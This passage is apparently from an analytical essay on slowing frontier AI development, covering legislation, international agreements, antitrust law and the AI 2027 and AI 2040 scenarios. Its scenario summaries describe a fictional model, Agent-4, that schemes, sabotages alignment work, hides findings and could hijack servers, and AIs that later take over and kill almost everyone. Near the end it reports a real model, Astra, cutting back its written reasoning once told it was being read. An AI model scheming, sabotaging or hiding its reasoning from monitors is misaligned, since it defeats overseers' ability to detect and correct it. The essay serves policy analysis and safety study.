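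Congress already has a bill on some of these subjects, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. Licensed organisations would continually assess the very largest developers, and the government could impose emergency restrictions if a catastrophe were imminent. The licensed organisations would judge whether a company's framework keeps the risk acceptable, so the bill comes closer to Amodei's testing proposals than to his waiting period. The opinion piece *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, describes the bill in detail.

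Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and permanently ban superintelligent AI. Common Dreams quotes Casar as saying that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

### Agreements between countries

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a letter from AI company employees to the US government, now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories ask for help developing the technical and governance tools for an international slowdown, but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. IFP, writing on the blog Noahpinion, thinks the letter depends on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that preparing a way to slow down is a good response.

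The signatories say that countries as well as companies are under pressure not to slow down alone. Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI adds that the effort will work only if it is international and that a badly designed effort could make things worse.

Amodei's September plan starts with evaluators inside companies, then moves to coordination among democracies, and then to coordination with China. The New Indian Express reports that he divides coordination with China into four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on self-improving AI. The two governments could therefore start with a danger they both fear and postpone the harder question of speed.

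Later that month, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, alongside their hotline for reporting incidents. According to Reuters, the American side calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Neither the talks nor the hotline limits how fast a country may develop AI. *AI 2040* imagines a treaty that does, but Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the leadership required for such a treaty to a fairy tale.

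### Which method of slowing down to use

Supporters of a joint slowdown disagree about what it should restrict. Amodei would block the training or use of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. OpenAI's thresholds work similarly. Under this method, a company that solves its safety problems can continue, so it has a reason to solve them.

The AI Futures Project saw the same advantages when it compared methods for American regulation. A company required to keep its risk low might choose a safer but less efficient design, or withdraw a model it caught misbehaving. A general slowdown would give it less reason to do either. The project suggested that several independent assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap the average estimate.

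For illustration, the project puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if takeoff happens at full speed, over 18 months. It guesses that regulation could cut this to 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. For three companies, that works out at about 1% a month each. But a slower takeoff lasts longer, so a limit that stays the same each month allows more risk in total:

| Monthly limit for each of three companies | Total risk over 18 months | Total risk over 30 months |
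|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 24% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 9% |

If the slowdown stretched takeoff to 30 months, the monthly risk limit would have to be just under 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. Assessors would therefore have to distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of 0.6%, although nobody can yet measure either reliably.

The AI Futures Project has since argued against relying on this method for now. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that disputes over individual models are unavoidable. He still wants the government to be able to block a model. Companies would also press the assessors for favourable estimates, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked.

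The project would prefer to limit the compute that companies use for AI research. In its example, a company has to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities. The company also has to publish nearly all of its results and code from the safety work, so if it secretly used that compute for capability research, its competitors would get the results.

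An auditor with access to a company's systems can check these percentages more easily than a model's risk, and they are the same for every company. But Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on inputs. The AI Futures Project also admits that most of the delay from a constant limit comes while AI is still relatively weak, whereas extra months are more valuable later in takeoff.

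Another option is to let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a stricter version of Amodei's waiting period. It would slow progress more as models become more capable, and companies could sell new models to the public before using them for research. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development have less reason to object, because if they are right, the rule would hardly slow progress.

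Lifland would pause AI research first and negotiate with China afterwards. A government could enforce a pause with little preparation by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The companies would keep earning money from existing models. However, they could stockpile training data beforehand, and their staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently.

Amodei objects to a pause because he worries about authoritarian countries, because AI has great benefits, and because he thinks companies can build it safely. Including China in the pause would remove only the first objection. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would show whether he and Lifland disagree mainly about what China would do or about how dangerous AI is.

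These methods can be combined. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with whatever is simplest to enforce and moving to risk limits once regulators have more experience. Limits on things an auditor can count also seem better suited to an early agreement between companies that distrust one another.

### Whether companies may agree to slow down

American law treats a company that slows down alone very differently from companies that agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. A court could see a pacing agreement as a way to restrict output or slow innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, and existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

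On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, but argue that an agreement to slow down together would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*. The companies' leaders had publicly endorsed pacing, which is not the same as agreeing on how much to slow down.

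Lawyers disagree about how strong such a case would be. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says competition economists look at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He thinks the companies should have talked about developing safety procedures together, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the end and is therefore lawful.

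According to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, was more open and offered to meet any company with a concern.

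Woodward also referred to a 2014 statement in which the government reassured companies they could share information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls the statement a useful model for sharing technical information about threats, but notes that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development. An article in Lawfare suggests that regulators should say they will weigh the benefits and harms of good-faith safety cooperation instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

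A law that sets the speed limit itself would avoid much of this problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. It would also bind companies that didn't want to join.

An agreement can also make products worse. Clubic describes a European case in which carmakers developed emissions technology together and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The fines came to about a billion dollars. A joint safety standard for AI could likewise discourage companies from doing more than the minimum.

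### Whether leaders want to freeze their position

David Sacks has accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext for building a cartel. He challenged them to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they refused, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. The French AI company Mistral made a similar accusation against some of its larger competitors.

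If every company slows down equally, the one in first place stays there. That makes an equal slowdown easy for the leader to accept, while companies that are behind give up their chance to overtake it.

A capability threshold has the opposite effect. Suppose Anthropic reaches a threshold two months before OpenAI and needs four months to show that its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI reaches the threshold while Anthropic is waiting, so Anthropic loses its lead. If both companies accepted binding thresholds like this, it would be harder to argue that they only wanted to protect their position. In August, Amodei said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, according to Fortune (2026).

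The burden of complying with the rules also affects who benefits. The FRONTIER Act reserves continual assessment for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, so small companies would escape the heaviest requirements. But if only a few organisations had licences to assess models, a company growing past those limits might wait months for an assessment. Established companies could also influence the standards. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences when its competitors can release their models.

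Motives are hard to prove. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by choosing assessors who don't depend on the leading companies, and by basing exemptions on both a developer's size and how capable its models are.

### Enforcement and countries outside the agreement

Competition can undermine promises that nobody enforces. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts two cases. In 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, did much to keep research on new DNA technologies from getting ahead of safety. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max airliner, and people died as a result. AI companies are commercial rivals too, so Boeing is probably the closer comparison.

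Countries also have to check what happens on foreign territory. The New Indian Express compares AI with nuclear testing. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It did not ban underground tests, which could not be detected that way. From outside, a data centre training a more capable model looks much like one answering customers' questions. A limit on the speed of AI development would therefore require inspectors or special equipment inside data centres.

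Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that treaties do little even to control nuclear weapons. Four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most American allies held back because they trusted the United States to defend them. This is a good reason to combine a treaty with other incentives, but it doesn't show that the treaty had no effect, because nobody knows how many countries would have built the bomb without it.

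The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down for a while even if China did not. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, although it puts the American lead at only four to eight months. It also thinks China might follow the American example, because China wants AI to be safe too. If China did not, American companies could speed up again before they lost their lead.

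An international slowdown could last for years, but the countries would have to trust the checks. The AI Futures Project recommends developing monitoring equipment for data centres now. Without it, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips to convince the other that it had stopped.

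## Scenarios in which the leading project slows down or races on

Because no country has tried a monitored slowdown lasting years, much of the thinking about one is in detailed scenarios. The AI Futures Project has written two long ones. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a company with a two-month lead either races on or slows down. *AI 2040*, from July 2026, recommends a joint slowdown and sketches four alternatives.

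### The vote in AI 2027

The leading company in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional American developer. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model Agent-2 in February 2027, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind.

AI systems do most of the research by then. OpenBrain's algorithms improve 25 times as fast as they would without AI, and DeepCent's 10 times as fast. At OpenBrain's speed, two months bring about four years of ordinary progress. In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which raises its speed-up to about 50 times, and puts it in charge of cybersecurity.

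Agent-4 is scheming against OpenBrain, but the safety team has only indirect evidence:

- Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks, as if the undisturbed model had been quietly sabotaging them.
- Probes that read activity inside the model pick up thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during tasks that give no reason for them.
- Experiments with deliberately misaligned models show that the company's methods could neither remove scheming reliably nor detect it.

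Each finding has an innocent explanation. The probes often raise false alarms, and the experiments show that scheming could go unnoticed, not that it is happening. Less worried staff add that an older model, Agent-3, checks all of Agent-4's code. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, but the company's leaders fear losing the lead to China.

In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. Opponents of a slowdown tell the committee that the United States would lose its lead unless it attacked Chinese data centres or negotiated a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes adding safety training and monitoring while continuing at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4, and the story splits according to which side wins.

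### Racing on

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the fault. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. In November DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader, frightened by American superiority and by his own researchers' evidence of misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the race continues.

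In this scenario, the lead has grown by half, and the leader uses none of it for safety. Supporters of a longer American lead expect it to ease the pressure to hurry, but in this case it makes a deal look unnecessary.

In *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. AI systems then take over much of the military build-up on both sides, and in 2029 they negotiate a peace that secretly serves their own goals. In mid-2030, the successor they designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

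### Spending the two months

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. The enlarged team questions isolated copies about their earlier work, and the copies contradict one another. The team discovers that Agent-4 had largely worked out how AI models work internally and had hidden its findings so that it could align the next model to itself. This evidence persuades OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

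The team then builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. It is still misaligned, but people would quickly notice any plotting. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December the two-month lead is gone.

OpenBrain stays in the race because it gets more compute. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has 10%. In January OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is readable and aligned. By February it is ahead again, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%.

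Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. Some researchers still beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close behind.

DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind, so China ends up with a misaligned superintelligence. The two AI systems avoid a war through a deal that gives the Chinese one a minority of the resources in space. OpenBrain's slowdown therefore makes its own AI safe but not its rival's. The committee controls the winning AI, and the authors think its members could plausibly either give up that power or keep it.

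For this ending to work, a lot has to go right:

- A leak and public anger force a decision while people can still carry it out.
- Agent-4 fails to stop the company from cutting it off.
- Researchers find a training method that works within about three months, and a model's written reasoning reveals its real aims.
- The rival American companies cooperate and give up their compute.
- China neither goes to war nor steals another model.
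- Nobody on the committee uses the AI to seize power early on.

If each of these had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all six would be 26%. The real chances are unknown and the six are probably related, but the calculation shows how a scenario can be unlikely even when each part of it is likely.

The second condition is hard to reconcile with the race ending. According to a footnote in that ending, Agent-4 could "more than likely" find ways to break into some of the servers it runs on, and might then control what staff see. In the slowdown ending, the same system loses its shared memory without resisting.

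Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point, which was harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. They describe this hopeful ending as muddling through with some luck, and call its assumptions about alignment optimistic. They think slowing down is the better choice at the vote, but they do not recommend the rest of the path. They add that many people, notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it.

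### Trading the lead for a deal

*AI 2040* starts from a similar world, in which superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Its Plan A is the path its writers would choose. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains that they had America make only good decisions while every other country behaves realistically, including by cheating when that benefits it.

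The president proposes a joint system of regulation to China. China accepts because it shares some of the fears and because it is losing, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States therefore gives up its lead as part of the deal.

Few companies design or make advanced chips, so the two governments can control where new ones go. Customer records and the size of data centres help them find existing chips, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could track down 98.5% of them. The chips move to data centres that both countries can audit, with monitoring technology that would take one to two years to prepare. Companies keep building models below a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time.

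In the mid-2030s they cap AI capability at about the level of the most brilliant people. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Around 2040, when people are confident that the systems are aligned, they give them the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. People continue to make ordinary policy. AI advances to superintelligence only after this handover.

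This pace is slow only compared with an uncontrolled takeoff. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

The slowdown can't last indefinitely, because treaties break down, chips and algorithms improve, and each side may have hidden chips that the other failed to find. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage with the hidden 1.5% of chips.

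The writers do not expect their plan to happen. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, by Friedman, reports that individual authors give it a 3–15% chance. Their own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. If the 3–15% is the chance that the agreement is adopted, the chance that it is adopted and stays intact for ten years is roughly 2–8%.

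### Four ways without that deal

SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* describes the plans as rival platforms in the 2028 presidential election. Under Plan B, an American-led coalition holds China back. Under Plan C, the United States spends its lead on safety work. Plan D is a race with no deal, and Plan S is an indefinite halt.

The plan letters resemble those in an earlier essay by Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, but Plan D here means the race itself rather than a small safety team inside a hurried company, as it did in his essay. The table uses his essay's estimates of the time available under Plans B and C because the stories for those two plans are much less detailed than the one for Plan A.

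| Story | What happens to the lead | Time gained | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Grows from two months to three | None | AI kills almost everyone |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Leader spends all two months, then regains a lead with more compute | 4 months | People control an aligned AI, but a small committee holds the power |
| Plan A | United States trades it for a tie | About 10 years | Aligned AI guards the peace |
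| Plan B | United States lengthens it by holding China back | 1 to 3 years | Open |
| Plan C | Leader spends most of it | 2 to 9 months | Handoff to AI, with a large risk of takeover |
| Plan D | Leader keeps racing | None | Superintelligence around 2030 |
| Plan S | It matters much less while everyone stops | Possibly more than 25 years | Open |

The company in the Plan C roadmap gets at most about a month of safety work for each month of lead. In *AI 2027*, two months of lead allow a four-month delay, but only because the government gives OpenBrain its competitors' chips. The AI Futures Project puts the current American lead at four to eight months. Plan A would give up that lead to gain ten years, or 15 to 30 months for each month of lead, because China slows down too. If the deal with China failed in its first year, the United States would have given up much of its lead for very little.

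A longer halt is more likely to fail this way. A 48% chance of serious trouble in ten years is about 6% a year, which would add up to about 80% over 25 years if the rate held. A complete halt might be easier to check than Plan A, so its yearly risk could be lower. But hidden chips would matter more, since the legal ones would not be doing research to stay ahead of them.

In a discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". It explained that it had sketched Plans B and S in less detail and left their endings ambiguous. One participant suggested a variant of Plan A that would restrict the supply of compute much more tightly and let algorithms improve, which he thought could often gain 15 to 30 years.

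A long halt is less valuable if people have no good use for the time, and others in the discussion asked what they would do with 25 more years. One answer was to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide how to build superintelligence. Defenders of the scenario replied that this was very unlikely to happen across the whole population within 60 years, and that smarter people might also race faster.

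### Scenarios with more than one leader

Most scenario exercises do not follow one leader's decision. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether automated research speeds up progress or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant developer or many competitors build advanced AI.

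The answer to the second question affects how much lead time a developer has. A dominant developer can choose to spend its lead on safety. When many developers compete, each has little time to spare, so a slowdown needs rules that bind them all. *AI 2027* covers only a fast takeoff with one dominant company in each country.

The AI Futures Project's later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes that assumption by putting two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. It also departs from the original at the shutdown of Agent-4. If OpenBrain used up its lead as fast as in the slowdown ending, both rivals would pass it after about a month. The president could still merge the companies, but there would be less reason to merge them around OpenBrain.

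*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science, is further from the subject. It combines six uncertainties into five contrasting futures for policymakers to plan with, which keeps them from fixing on one path. It is less useful for a company deciding whether to pause for two months or four, because it does not work through that decision step by step.

### Stories as evidence

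Kokotajlo and colleagues say that being concrete made them notice questions they had missed in abstract arguments. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, got feedback from more than 100 people, and offered prizes for alternative scenarios. They acknowledge that predicting what a superhuman AI would do is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

These are good reasons to write scenarios, but they do not make a particular ending more likely. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely, because it also has to come true, even though it makes the story easier to picture and therefore to believe. The slowdown ending is especially weak evidence that slowing down works, because it was written to find a path to a good outcome. It is better evidence about what such a path would require.

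Small changes to a few numbers would also change the endings. If China had not stolen Agent-2 and had stayed six months behind, OpenBrain might have given up the same two months and kept a four-month lead, without needing its competitors' chips. The result of the vote would be reversed if two people changed sides.

The hidden chips in *AI 2040* also matter. *AI 2027* assumes that a secret cluster with 5% of a country's former compute can do research at roughly 5% of the former speed. By that rule, ten years of secret work with 1.5% of the chips equals less than two months at full speed. If inspectors missed 5% of the chips, the same ten years would equal six months, which is how long OpenBrain takes to get from Agent-3 to Agent-4.

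Some readers of *AI 2040* think the plan pays too much attention to chips. One argued that researchers who publish freely will probably find a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict sharing such research. The AI Futures Project replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety claims, but it was open to the idea if governments were willing. Another reader asked why the deal would survive such a discovery, since either government could then run superintelligence in secret. If the first reader is right about efficient methods, Plan A has much less than a decade to work.

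### Whether governments would act this way

Friedman's main objection is that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. The writers answer that Plan A is a recommendation, and Astral Codex Ten calls it a floor, something people can compare other proposals against. That is a reasonable defence of Plan A as a goal, but it means the scenario shows what a wise government could do and gives little evidence about whether real governments would do it.

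The AI Futures Project's own forecast, *AI 2027*, is pessimistic about a deal between the United States and China. Chinese approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere in August. In the race ending, the president turns down a pause. In the slowdown ending, the two governments discuss a deal in December but do nothing. They reach an agreement only after superhuman AI systems have negotiated it for them. *AI 2040* needs people to reach one themselves, years earlier, which fits the low odds its writers give it.

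A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* thought it left out an obvious possibility, that politicians might take over the AI companies if they came to believe in superintelligence. A milder version happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where the government forces a merger and shares control. A takeover would make it easier for a country to spend its lead on safety, because one authority could stop every company at once, but it would also concentrate power.

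On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discussed what had led him to change his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A.

### The assumed leads and the real ones

*AI 2027* put the Chinese company DeepCent about six months behind the American leader in mid-2026, close to the real average of seven. But it overestimated the lead of one American company over another. In the scenario, OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind, while real front-runners have typically held first place for only about seven weeks. The later version, with rivals one month behind, looks more realistic.

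The scenario also gave China too much compute. It put American companies at 70% of the world's AI compute in mid-2027 and China at 10%, a ratio of seven to one, but the ratio is now about 16 to one. A national slowdown in the US would therefore start with a larger compute lead than the scenario assumes, but no company could count on getting its rivals' chips.

AI research is speeding up roughly on the schedule in the *AI 2027* scenario, which treats half of AI progress as coming from algorithms. On that assumption, the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic, about 80% of it due to AI, would mean that AI is making algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast. The scenario has a two- to threefold speed-up in January 2027. METR's estimate is very uncertain, and the much steeper speed-up later in the scenario may not follow.

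Real companies have also had to decide how to respond to worrying behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face was less ambiguous than the probes and noise tests in the story, but it did not show long-term scheming like Agent-4's. OpenAI partially paused for a few weeks and then released Astra. This response is closer to the compromise that OpenBrain's chief executive proposes than to either side of the vote.

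Astra also bears on the slowdown ending's most important technical assumption, that OpenBrain can regain control of its models by reading their reasoning. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less. A developer that used a two-month lead to try the same method might have less reasoning to read than OpenBrain did.
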